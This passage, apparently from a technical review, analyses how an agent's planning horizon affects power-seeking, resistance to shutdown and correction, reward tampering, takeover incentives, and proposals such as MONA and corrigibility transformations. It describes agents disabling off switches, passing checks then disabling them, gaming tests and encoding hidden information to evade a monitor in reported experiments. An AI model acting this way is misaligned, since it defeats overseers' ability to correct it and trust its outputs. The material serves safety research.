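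| Optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of long-run outcomes, and so to avoid shutdown | none (average reward) | proved |
| Optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents | γ near 1 | conjectured |

The result that holds for any γ requires one action to leave the agent at least the same options as the other. With the states relabeled, every path open after the action with fewer options must have an exact counterpart after the other action, with the same timing. The agent must also have no other way to reach the states that follow either action.

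The theorem doesn't cover resources that take time to gather, as most do. An agent with more money can usually do everything it could do before and more, but the delay in getting the money breaks the match between the paths. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a choice between two options now and three options one step later, where the answer changes at γ = ⅔. Only the results for long horizons apply to such resources. How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the map, and a long enough delay can push that threshold arbitrarily close to 1.

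The result for average reward doesn't depend on delays or one-off penalties. In a grid world from a well-known textbook, the agent can settle in any of 11 states, one of which represents shutdown. If rewards are independent draws, each state is equally likely to be the best place to settle, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the long run for 10 out of 11 reward functions. This remains true even if the agent needs a long and complicated series of actions to avoid shutdown.

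Early versions of the paper assumed independent rewards. As Thorstad explains, the version published in 2021 instead rearranges the rewards among the states and counts how many arrangements favour each action. Suppose one door leads to outcome X and another to a choice between Y and Z, with the same timing. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to the three outcomes. The door with the choice is better in four of them, because X gets the 3 in only two. "Most" in the published theorems refers to counts like this one.

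Turner and colleagues also expect far-sighted optimal policies to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". This is a conjecture, and their model contains only one agent. They leave open when a POWER-seeking agent would take power away from others. The theorems also concern optimal policies, and Turner later doubted how much we can learn from such results about trained systems.

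An older model, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, deals with resources directly. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes it in detail. An agent moves resources between regions of a universe and adds up its rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting. The agent strips a region it doesn't care about if it can get more resources out than it puts in and can use the proceeds elsewhere. It also strips a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in that region.

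The number of steps now serves as the horizon. If the agent loses 100 once by stripping a region and gains 1 per step elsewhere, it needs more than 100 steps to make a net gain. If it instead loses something in the stripped region at every step, extra steps increase both the loss and the gain. Thorstad points out that designers could make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live. By the same theorem, the agent would then move resources to them.

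### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad's main objection in 2026 is that the theorems support the wrong claim. To show that AI systems are likely to cause a catastrophe by seeking power, one must show that they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems show that agents tend to keep their options open, which an agent might do to save whales. A longer horizon can make an agent willing to give up more for future options, but it doesn't determine whether getting them would harm anyone.

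He also argues that designers could use the theorems to make agents harmless. Suppose they add a large region called Dreamland, which the agent can move around freely but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem for any γ implies that, for most reward functions, entering it is better than entering an ordinary room. With 90 places to settle in Dreamland and 10 elsewhere, nine out of ten agents with random goals and very long horizons would go there.

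If this worked, the threat would be easy to fix. It might fail because a capable agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, but then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour, including resistance to shutdown. The dilemma arises at every discount factor because the theorem it relies on holds at every discount factor.

Another objection is that we can learn little about what training is likely to produce from the fact that most rearrangements of an agent's rewards would make it avoid shutdown. Thorstad says he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. This objection doesn't depend on the horizon. It also doesn't affect the examples with one known goal, since the fish owner's behaviour changes with γ whatever other goals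 the owner might have had.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They concede that the right distribution of rewards could make almost any action look generally useful. But they note that rewards for cleaning rooms, making coffee or creating vaccines all seem to favour seeking power, because a deactivated agent can't earn any of them. They suspect the same holds for most goals people would give a system, though they haven't proved it.

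In his 2024 paper, Thorstad also objects that the theorems treat AI systems as clever enough to overpower humanity but model them as simple reward maximisers with no grasp of morality. If the model is too simple, the discount thresholds may be unreliable too, because a system that doesn't maximise a discounted sum has no discount factor γ to compare with them.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from randomly chosen desires, and finds that rational agents with such desires tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their current desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but doubts that this leads to seizing power, since disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

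Some of these tendencies depend on the horizon more than others. If an agent can have outcome A, outcome B or a coin toss between them, the toss is never better than both, even if this is the agent's last choice. But preserving desires and options matters only to an agent that gives some weight to later steps.

### A defence without a discount factor

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends, with qualifications, the idea that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. His model leaves out per-step rewards and discounting. The agent makes a finite series of choices, possibly with chance events along the way, and cares only about the final outcome. Its preferences are random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

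Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities that an agent can give to the possible outcomes. If one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Such an agent will also accept some risk or give something up to get the more powerful option.

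These results don't depend on γ because the agent loses nothing by waiting. Suppose it can choose between two outcomes now or among three others later. If no two of the five are equally good, an agent with random goals chooses the larger set three times out of five, however long the wait. Tarsney's results therefore fit very patient agents best. A discounting agent could still count the delay as part of the outcome, but then late outcomes would no longer be as likely as early ones to be its favourite.

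Tarsney also proves that no ranking by power can always predict which option an agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the other nine equally likely.

| Agent's goals | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it raises one |
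|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers protection from the one bad outcome to a better chance of the one good outcome, and an agent that is hard to please has the opposite preference. We can't tell which option an unknown agent is more likely to choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

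In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent can gain power without others losing any. In his example, friends ordering pizza all go along with whatever anyone suggests, so each has complete control over the toppings. He expects conflict when agents want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney argues that the case for predicting power-seeking is strongest when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it wants. If the agent had many strong rivals, seeking power would be risky and bring much less, so the theorems would predict little.

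Adding a discount factor γ shows how the horizon affects this argument. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step. It can instead spend 1,000 steps without reward on a bid for power, then earn 10 per step forever if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The bid is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 1/(10 × γ¹⁰⁰⁰).

| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
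| 0.997 | 333 | never worth it |
| 0.998 | 500 | 74% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 27% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 11% |
| No discounting (average reward) | – | 10% |

If rivals limit the prize to 1.5 per step, the agent would bid only if its chance of success were above 67 per cent, even without discounting. At γ = 0.999, it would not bid even if success were certain.

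## Does a longer horizon make an agent resist shutdown and correction?

An agent with no reason to try to gain power may still benefit from disabling its off switch, which usually takes far less effort and protects all its later rewards. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when people press a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard, the third of which concerns the agent's patience.

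### What an agent would pay to control the button

Thornley's First Theorem covers situations where an agent can, without giving anything up, change the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. If the agent's preferences meet six conditions, it lowers that chance when it prefers to keep running and raises it when it prefers to stop.

The Second Theorem implies that a useful agent will rarely be neutral between a short life and a long one. Suppose an agent searches for facts and, for any given length of life, prefers to find more of them. If it can find between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs.

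In practice, interfering with the button takes time, energy or computing power, and the Third Theorem takes this into account. Thornley represents the agent's life as a list of utilities, one for each step. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means the agent gets 6 at the first step and 2 at the second, then shuts down at the third because someone pressed the button. He assumes the agent cares only about what is on the list.

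The theorem requires the agent to be minimally patient, which means that it sometimes accepts less now for more later. Let i be its utility at some step and j its utility at a later one, with all other steps held fixed. For at least one choice of these utilities, there must be an amount e and multiples k and l such that the agent prefers

⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, and ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩.

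The agent gives up e now to gain ke later, and it turns down an extra e now if it would lose le later as a result. If the two steps are adjacent, a discounting agent has both preferences whenever k and l are greater than 1/γ. This threshold is 2 at γ = 0.5 and about 1.01 at γ = 0.99.

Now compare ⟨i, j⟩ with ⟨i, shutdown⟩, where someone presses the button before the agent can collect j. Two further assumptions do the work here. Completeness means that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. There are three cases:

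- If the agent prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to shutdown, it must also prefer ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to shutdown, since it likes that even better. It is willing to give up e now to prevent the shutdown.
- If it prefers shutdown to ⟨i, j⟩, it must also prefer shutdown to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, which it likes even less. It is willing to forgo e now to bring the shutdown about.
- If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

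Thornley illustrates the first case with the fact-finding agent. He argues that, to be of much use, the agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first, so it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. An extra step in which it finds nothing makes no difference to it, so ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ is as good as ⟨50, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. So the agent would give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second and find 101 facts then instead.

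A discounting agent makes this trade if γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. At γ = 0.99 it would give up as many as 99 facts. More patient agents will therefore give up more to influence the button, and Thornley argues that impatient agents are usually less useful.

The theorem doesn't imply that an agent can ever influence the shutdown button without giving up more than it is willing to sacrifice. When Thornley considers training impatient agents, he says the key question is whether people can keep the sacrifice needed to interfere with the button larger than the agent would accept.

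The theorem also doesn't settle whether the agent prevents shutdown or causes it. An agent that loses reward for as long as it runs would accept an extra loss to have someone switch it off, and the more patient it is, the larger the loss it would accept. The argument fails without Completeness, so Thornley is exploring agents that have no preference between lives of different lengths.

### Shutdown, correction and pauses

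Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and there is a 10 per cent chance that humans will press the button at the next step and shut it down for good. If they don't, the danger is over. The agent can disable the button now at a one-off cost of 5. Disabling it saves an expected 0.1 × γ/(1−γ), which is more than 5 when

γ > 5/5.1, or about 0.980.

An agent therefore disables the button if its effective horizon is longer than 51 steps and leaves it alone if the horizon is shorter. A gain-optimal agent would accept any finite loss of reward to disable the button, because doing so raises its expected long-run average reward from 0.9 to 1.

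The agent may lose less if humans correct it instead of shutting it down. Suppose that pressing the button changes the agent's goal, and that its behaviour would then earn only 0.8 per step as measured by its current goal. The loss is a fifth as large as the loss from shutdown but still permanent, so the agent gives up 5 units of reward to prevent the correction if γ is above 5/5.02, or about 0.996.

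A pause differs from a permanent shutdown because the agent stops losing reward when the pause ends. If pressing the button stops the agent for 10 steps, it loses at most 10 units of reward. If the chance of a press is 10 per cent, the expected loss is at most 1 unit, so no discounted agent would give up 5 units to avoid it, however long its horizon.

| Discount factor | Most it pays to avoid a 10% chance of shutdown | Of a correction | Of a 10-step pause |
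|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 0.98 | 4.9 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 1.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 19.98 | 0.99 |

A gain-optimal agent, which ignores finite losses, may either accept the pause or pay to avoid it, while a bias-optimal agent accepts it.

Repeated pauses permanently lower an agent's average reward. Suppose every working step carries a 10 per cent chance of a 10-step pause. The agent then spends half its time paused, and disabling the button raises its long-run average reward from 0.5 to 1 per step. It will give up a reward of 5 to do so once γ is above about 0.92, an effective horizon of only 13 steps. Frequent interruptions to check on an agent may therefore give it more reason to resist than a single risk of permanent shutdown would.

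A recurring risk of permanent shutdown gives an even stronger incentive to disable the switch. In Saklakov's model, the agent gives up one step's reward to disable the switch, and otherwise faces shutdown with probability p at every step. The threshold then simplifies to γ = 1/(1+√p), an effective horizon of 1 + 1/√p steps. The threshold in the hazard example is longer, at 1 + 1/p steps, because the agent there gives up half its income at every step to play safe. With a one-in-a-million risk per step, the thresholds are about a thousand steps for disabling the switch and about a million for playing safe.

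Saklakov also calculates the largest extra loss of reward the agent would accept to tamper with the switch. At p = 0.01, this is about 49 units at γ = 0.99 and about 908 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9, the agent leaves the switch alone even if tampering brings no extra loss. As γ approaches 1, the acceptable loss grows without limit, as does the penalty needed to prevent the one-off gamble.

The model assumes that every attempt to resist shutdown succeeds. If attempts can fail, a longer horizon can still justify giving up a lot of reward to resist, but only if resisting improves the agent's chance of survival. In the earlier example, the agent faces a one-off 10 per cent chance of shutdown, so it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if it leaves the button alone. If humans always shut it down when they catch it tampering, an attempt with a 90 per cent chance of success or less isn't worth giving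 up any reward for, whatever the discount factor. With a 95 per cent chance of success, the agent gives up 5 units of reward to try only if γ is above about 0.990.

### When patience favours asking first

A patient agent has a reason to defer to humans if they can save it from a lasting mistake. Suppose an agent has a plan with a 90 per cent chance of yielding a reward of 1 per step for ever and a 10 per cent chance of yielding −1 per step instead. The agent can start at once, after which nobody can stop it, or spend one step without reward while a human checks the plan. If the plan is bad, the human vetoes it and every later reward is 0.

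Starting at once is worth 0.8/(1−γ), because the expected reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per step. Waiting is worth 0.9γ/(1−γ). The agent therefore waits when

γ > 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89,

which is an effective horizon of 9 steps. A less patient agent goes ahead without asking because it gives too much weight to the reward it would lose by waiting.

This is a version of the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. A machine can act at once and bypass its off switch, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. The machine is meant to do what the human wants but is uncertain what that is. The human knows more about their own wants, so their decision to stop the machine gives it useful information.

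The agent's uncertainty must therefore be about something the human's decision can reveal. Suppose instead that the agent's reward is 1 per step whenever the plan goes ahead, whatever the human wants, and the human still vetoes one plan in ten. Starting at once is now worth 1/(1−γ), always more than the 0.9γ/(1−γ) from waiting. This agent never asks, and the reward it would give up to escape the veto rises from 1.9 at γ = 0.9 to 10.9 at γ = 0.99. The human behaves the same way in both cases, but patience makes the uncertain agent defer and this one resist.

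An agent that shares the human's aims may still stop asking as it becomes more confident. If it thinks its plan has a probability q of being bad, it waits only if its effective horizon is longer than 1/q − 1 steps. This threshold is 9 steps when q is 10 per cent, 99 when it is 1 per cent and 999 when it is 0.1 per cent.

Deference also depends on how reliable the human is. Suppose the human catches every bad plan but also vetoes some good ones. Even an extremely patient agent waits only if the human vetoes less than q/(1−q) of good plans, where q is the probability the agent assigns to the plan being bad. When the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the plan is bad, it tolerates an error rate of up to about 11 per cent. When it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, it won't wait for a human who wrongly vetoes 2 per cent of good plans, however long its horizon.

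In off-switch games where each side sees only part of the situation, giving the human more information can make the machine less inclined to wait, because the human also learns something from its choice to wait. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites this result from Garber and colleagues.

### Does a request to stop change the agent's mind?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) uses the same idea to argue that Thornley's First Theorem leaves out the most important case. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences also has a reason to comply. Thorstad notes that Neth (2025) disputes how far the off-switch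 game supports this kind of argument.

The agent's horizon can affect how much weight it gives to such a warning. Suppose it earns 1 per step and a request to stop convinces it that continuing carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The disaster would begin in 50 steps and bring −20 per step from then on, and stopping later wouldn't prevent it. Continuing is then worth (1 − 2.1γ⁵⁰)/(1−γ), while stopping is worth 0. The agent complies if γ is above about 0.985, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 68 steps. With a lower γ, it continues even though it assigns the same probability to disaster.

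This works only if the disaster lowers the agent's own reward. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects agents to ignore urgent warnings must show that the agents will badly misunderstand human preferences or care very little about them. He says agents that don't always do what people want are very different from agents that would cause a catastrophe after being told not to.

Designers could also try training an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts this would be enough, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training. Even a general aversion might be too weak. If the agent in the shutdown example treats interference as a loss of 50 instead of 5, it leaves the button alone at γ = 0.99 but disables it at any γ above about 0.998.

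Thorstad also criticises a 2023 theorem by Krakovna and Kramar about situations that never arose in training. Suppose an agent faces such a situation and its reward function makes shutdown the best choice. If we swap the reward for being shut down with the reward of a state that the agent can keep returning to, shutdown is no longer the best choice when γ is high enough. How high γ must be depends on how long the agent takes to reach that state, as in the distracting-reward example.

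If training never involved either state, both reward functions fit it equally well. Krakovna and Kramar assume the agent is equally likely to have learned either one, so each additional state of this kind makes shutdown less likely to be optimal. Thorstad rejects this assumption because trained systems carry over what they learn to similar cases. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino garden snake just because it has never seen one.

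### Why no single reward is enough

The agent in the veto example defers because its reward matches what the human wants. Nayebi considers what happens when the reward may be wrong or open to tampering. He uses five criteria for corrigibility, adapted from Soares and colleagues. The agent must shut down when asked, not prevent its own shutdown, not seek shutdown, build only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

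He proves that no single reward function can secure all five if the agent maximises its discounted sum, for any γ between 0 and 1. The result covers a class of environments with finitely many states, which the agent may observe only in part. They have three special features:

- Shutting down gives a reward of 0 for ever.
- One action lets the agent tamper with its reward, permanently replacing it with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward.
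- Some states are catastrophic for humans but still give the agent a positive reward.

The proof first shows that an agent won't choose to shut down if it can expect any positive reward from continuing. It then shows that the agent always tampers when it can, since nothing else yields as much reward. Finally, if the only route to a very high reward leads through a catastrophe, there is an environment in which the optimal policy takes that route.

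The result holds at every discount factor partly because the proof counts the higher reward from the moment of tampering. If the higher reward began one step later, a sufficiently impatient agent wouldn't tamper. For example, if ordinary rewards were at most 1 and the tampered reward were 3, an agent that could already earn 1 per step would tamper only if γ were above ⅓.

A one-step delay would also let the designer penalise the act of tampering before the reward changes. In the same example, the penalty would have to exceed 197 at γ = 0.99 and 1,997 at γ = 0.999. Nayebi's assumptions rule out such a penalty, because tampering would replace it too.

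### Ranked objectives

Nayebi addresses this by giving the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible side effects, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for lying, causing such side effects or failing to wait for approval.

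Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the task is worth between −1 and 1, and side effects either count in full or not at all. The agent gets +7 for waiting and −7 for acting without approval or switching itself off. It also gets +4 for telling the truth or −4 for lying, and −3 for side effects. If it waits and does everything else as badly as possible, it scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, which is still higher than the −7 + 4 + 1 = −2 it scores if it acts without approval and does everything else perfectly. The agent therefore always waits in a one-round game, and Nayebi proves that it meets every criterion that applies to a single round.

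Nayebi argues that these gaps let the design escape his impossibility result. But the weighted total is still a single number at each step, so the tampering argument would apply again if some action could permanently replace that total with a number more than twice as high. The design therefore depends on protecting the objectives. Nayebi suggests hard-wiring them and counting any change to them as a side effect.

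Longer games are harder because a violation now can bring higher scores later. Nayebi's multi-round theorem requires each safety margin, meaning the least that the agent gains in one round by correcting a given kind of violation, to exceed

2 × B_max × γ/(1−γ),

where B_max is a limit on how far the score in one round can be from zero, in either direction. The whole expression is a limit on what later rounds could add in return for the violation, and it grows with the effective horizon. With the weights above, B_max is 7 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 20 and the smallest margin is 1, so γ must be below 1/41.

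Nayebi writes that suitable weights exist for γ up to ⅓ at best, but his own ranking of the weights means the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. This is because the margin for side effects is at most the fourth weight, while B_max is more than four times that weight, since the first three weights are all larger. An agent with γ below 1/9 is almost myopic, with an effective horizon of less than 1.13 steps.

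For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests capping the size of the rewards, known as clipping. Using the same cap in every round doesn't help if the discount factor γ is ½ or more, because the score in any one round can change by at most twice the cap, and later rounds together can still add at least that much.

When the condition does hold, an agent that plans perfectly and has learned its objectives exactly never commits a violation. If it makes small errors, Nayebi's limit on the chance of a violation over T rounds is

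error × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where the error term combines mistakes in planning and in the learned objectives, and C is larger when the safety margins are tight. With the weights above and γ = 0.02, this comes to about 29,000 times the error for three rounds, and each further round multiplies it by about 50. The limit grows so fast because a very impatient agent gives later rounds almost no weight. A plan can be nearly optimal from the first round's point of view and still include violations a few rounds later. So the margins require a short horizon, but a short horizon weakens the guarantee for later rounds.

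Nayebi's other multi-round guarantees are also weak. He represents gradual loss of human control by a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Even if the agent commits no violations, he guarantees only that the chance of the meter passing 0.9 within ten rounds is at most 96 per cent. He also guarantees that humans end up no worse off than if they had shut the agent down at the start, but only if the task has the maximum value in every round and there are no errors.

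He also considers agents whose objectives an attacker has overwritten. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary such agent will ever violate the criteria. He proves that repeated simulation can efficiently check an agent's behavior over a fixed number of steps. But an agent patient enough to wait until the check ends can pass it and then disable its off switch.

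## Can an agent be made safer by shortening its horizon?

Patient agents will give up more than impatient ones to disable an off switch, so a designer might want to give an agent a short horizon.

### Steep discounting and deadlines

The simplest way to shorten an agent's horizon is to lower its discount factor, γ. Thornley considers this option but cautions that impatient agents are usually less useful. Whether a designer can have both safety and usefulness depends on how long the agent's task takes.

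The agent in the earlier shutdown example gives up 5 units of reward to disable its button only if γ is above about 0.980. Suppose it also faces a separate choice between a quick job that pays 1 at once and a project that pays 10 at the end. If the project takes 30 steps, the agent chooses it when γ is above 0.926, so with γ between 0.926 and 0.980 it does the project and leaves the button alone. If the project takes 150 steps, the agent chooses it only when γ is above 0.985, and it then also disables the button.

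Much steeper discounting seems to rule out even plans with enormous rewards. Suppose that seizing the world's resources would multiply an agent's reward by 10³⁰, which is about 2¹⁰⁰. If the weight of future reward halves every second, a takeover that takes more than 100 seconds is worth less to the agent than its ordinary reward now. A designer could start with such an agent and lengthen its horizon as confidence in it grows. The agent itself would have no reason to lengthen its horizon, because a more patient version would sacrifice immediate rewards for later ones that the current agent hardly values.

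This calculation assumes that the agent must give up some reward to start the takeover. If the first move requires no sacrifice, such as sending a message while it waits for other work, any γ above 0 is enough to make the takeover optimal. Steep discounting also doesn't prevent growth that increases reward at every stage. If each new machine raises output within a second and also helps to build the next machine, an agent that maximizes output over only the next second will keep building them.

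*Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* describes a stranger side effect of discounting. If an agent's weights count from a fixed starting date, its later rewards become almost worthless compared with its earlier ones. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the weight falls to roughly 0.1 per cent after 70 years. At 90 per cent a second, it falls that far in three seconds. An agent that thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that time travel is possible might then do best to search for a way back to the start. The suggested remedy is to keep resetting the agent's utility function so that the past has little or no weight. One reply to the proposal is that the search may not be worthwhile even for an enormous reward, because an extra hour of searching may barely change the chance of success. The problem can't arise in an MDP, where no action affects past rewards.

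A deadline also limits how far ahead an agent looks. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) discuss Dalrymple's 2022 idea of a shutdown timer, which makes the agent prefer to shut down after a set time. They think a timer would help, but that there may be no duration long enough for the agent to be capable and short enough for it to be safe. In the shutdown example without discounting, disabling the button loses the agent 5 units of reward but saves a tenth of all later reward, so the agent disables it whenever more than 50 steps remain after the current one. A shorter deadline removes this incentive, but an agent close to its deadline may take risks it would refuse earlier.

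### One-step training with an overseer's foresight

A myopic agent can still do long tasks if someone else looks ahead for it. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train agents with γ = 0 but add to the reward an overseer's estimate of how much each action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

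In the hazard example, a myopic agent takes the risky action because its immediate reward is 2 rather than 1. An overseer can change this by adding the expected value of the future to each action's immediate reward, but the agent's caution then depends on the overseer's horizon. Suppose the overseer assumes that the agent will play safe from the next step on. With a discount factor of 0.995, the safe action scores 1 + 199 = 200 and the risky one 2 + 197 = 199, so the agent plays safe. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe action scores 100 and the risky one 100.01, so the agent takes the risk.

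MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. In the multi-step kind, an early action sets up a later one, and neither would be enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this by giving the early action credit for the later reward, which MONA doesn't do. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the state and rewards of the current step. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

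The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. Both training methods used the same rewards.

After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically repeated one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It received less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers held back.

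The loan setting tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

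The ordinary agent scored above the 0.4 limit, although the monitor hardly ever penalised it. It had learned to describe the same facts more negatively for English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored close to the limit, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

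Camera Dropbox, the last setting, is a small grid where the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should get only one reward. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera, then push both boxes into the hole.

In this setting, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, a one-step agent did the task as intended, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still performed well without hacking. When the camera was harder to block, longer horizons were safe too. A designer who knew how many steps the shortest hack took could set the horizon just below that number, but designers rarely know this.

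*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original researchers' released data. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

### How much approval can depend on outcomes

Hacking can return if the overseer's approval depends on what happens after the action. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which swayed the frozen model's decisions.

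They describe a range of ways to produce approval. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out the whole episode and rewards the action for the final result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect that the overseer should often predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.

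Heath began to explore this range by replacing exact approval with classifiers trained on sample episodes to tell intended behaviour from hacking. The agent in the best run never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The experiments therefore can't establish whether learned approval is safe, and they didn't include approval based on playing episodes out.

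Even with good approval, Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to earn less reward than ordinary ones, almost by definition. They give the example of Move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues prefer better monitoring to MONA for current systems. They developed MONA for future systems whose plans humans may be unable to evaluate.

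MONA also can't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that lists the expected answer to each test. A shorter horizon doesn't always reduce reward. In one example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

An overseer with perfect foresight would prevent the loss of reward, but would also remove the protection that a short horizon provides. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the highest long-run reward available after each action, the myopic agent behaves exactly like an optimal far-sighted one, so it would disable its off switch if the far-sighted agent would.

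### A myopic agent that accepts correction

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to keep long-run performance without this resistance to shutdown. The method starts with any reward function and discount factor. Let Q(s,a) be the long-run value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent with γ = 0 and Q as its reward is formally myopic, but Q already includes what the agent would lose if humans shut it down or changed its goal. With myopia alone, the agent therefore still resists shutdown, but for the sake of its current reward instead of later ones.

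Hudson's solution is to let the agent refuse, at no cost, any shutdown order or goal update that comes through the proper channel. Each action a then has a version a₀ that refuses such orders and a version a₁ that accepts them. Both versions earn the value predicted for refusing, and accepting earns a small bonus δ as well:

reward for a₀ = Q(s,a₀)

reward for a₁ = Q(s,a₀) + δ.

The table applies this to the shutdown example with an original discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus of 1.

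| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse orders | 100 | 100 |
| Leave the button alone, accept orders | 90.1 | 101 |
| Disable the button, refuse orders | 95 | 95 |
| Disable the button, accept orders | 95 | 96 |

If the original agent can't refuse orders, it disables the button because 95 is more than 90.1. If it can refuse without penalty, it leaves the button alone and refuses, because disabling the button always loses 5 and adds no protection. The transformed reward then makes accepting slightly better than refusing. The result is therefore the same at every original discount factor.

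Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include preventing updates for its own sake. The transformed agent accepts proper updates, and until one arrives, it takes the actions that would be best under the original goal if it could refuse updates. The proof of equal performance assumes that the world responds the same way to the transformed agent as to the original. Disabling the button must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise it would be indifferent to doing so. An extension of the method covers any new agents the agent builds.

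The agent has no reason to provoke a shutdown, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept a shutdown order, whether or not one arrives. It also can't gain by tampering with its goal or beliefs. The reward doesn't depend on what happens next, so the trainer can award it after the agent chooses an action but before it takes effect. In Nayebi's impossibility proof, by contrast, tampering raises the reward immediately.

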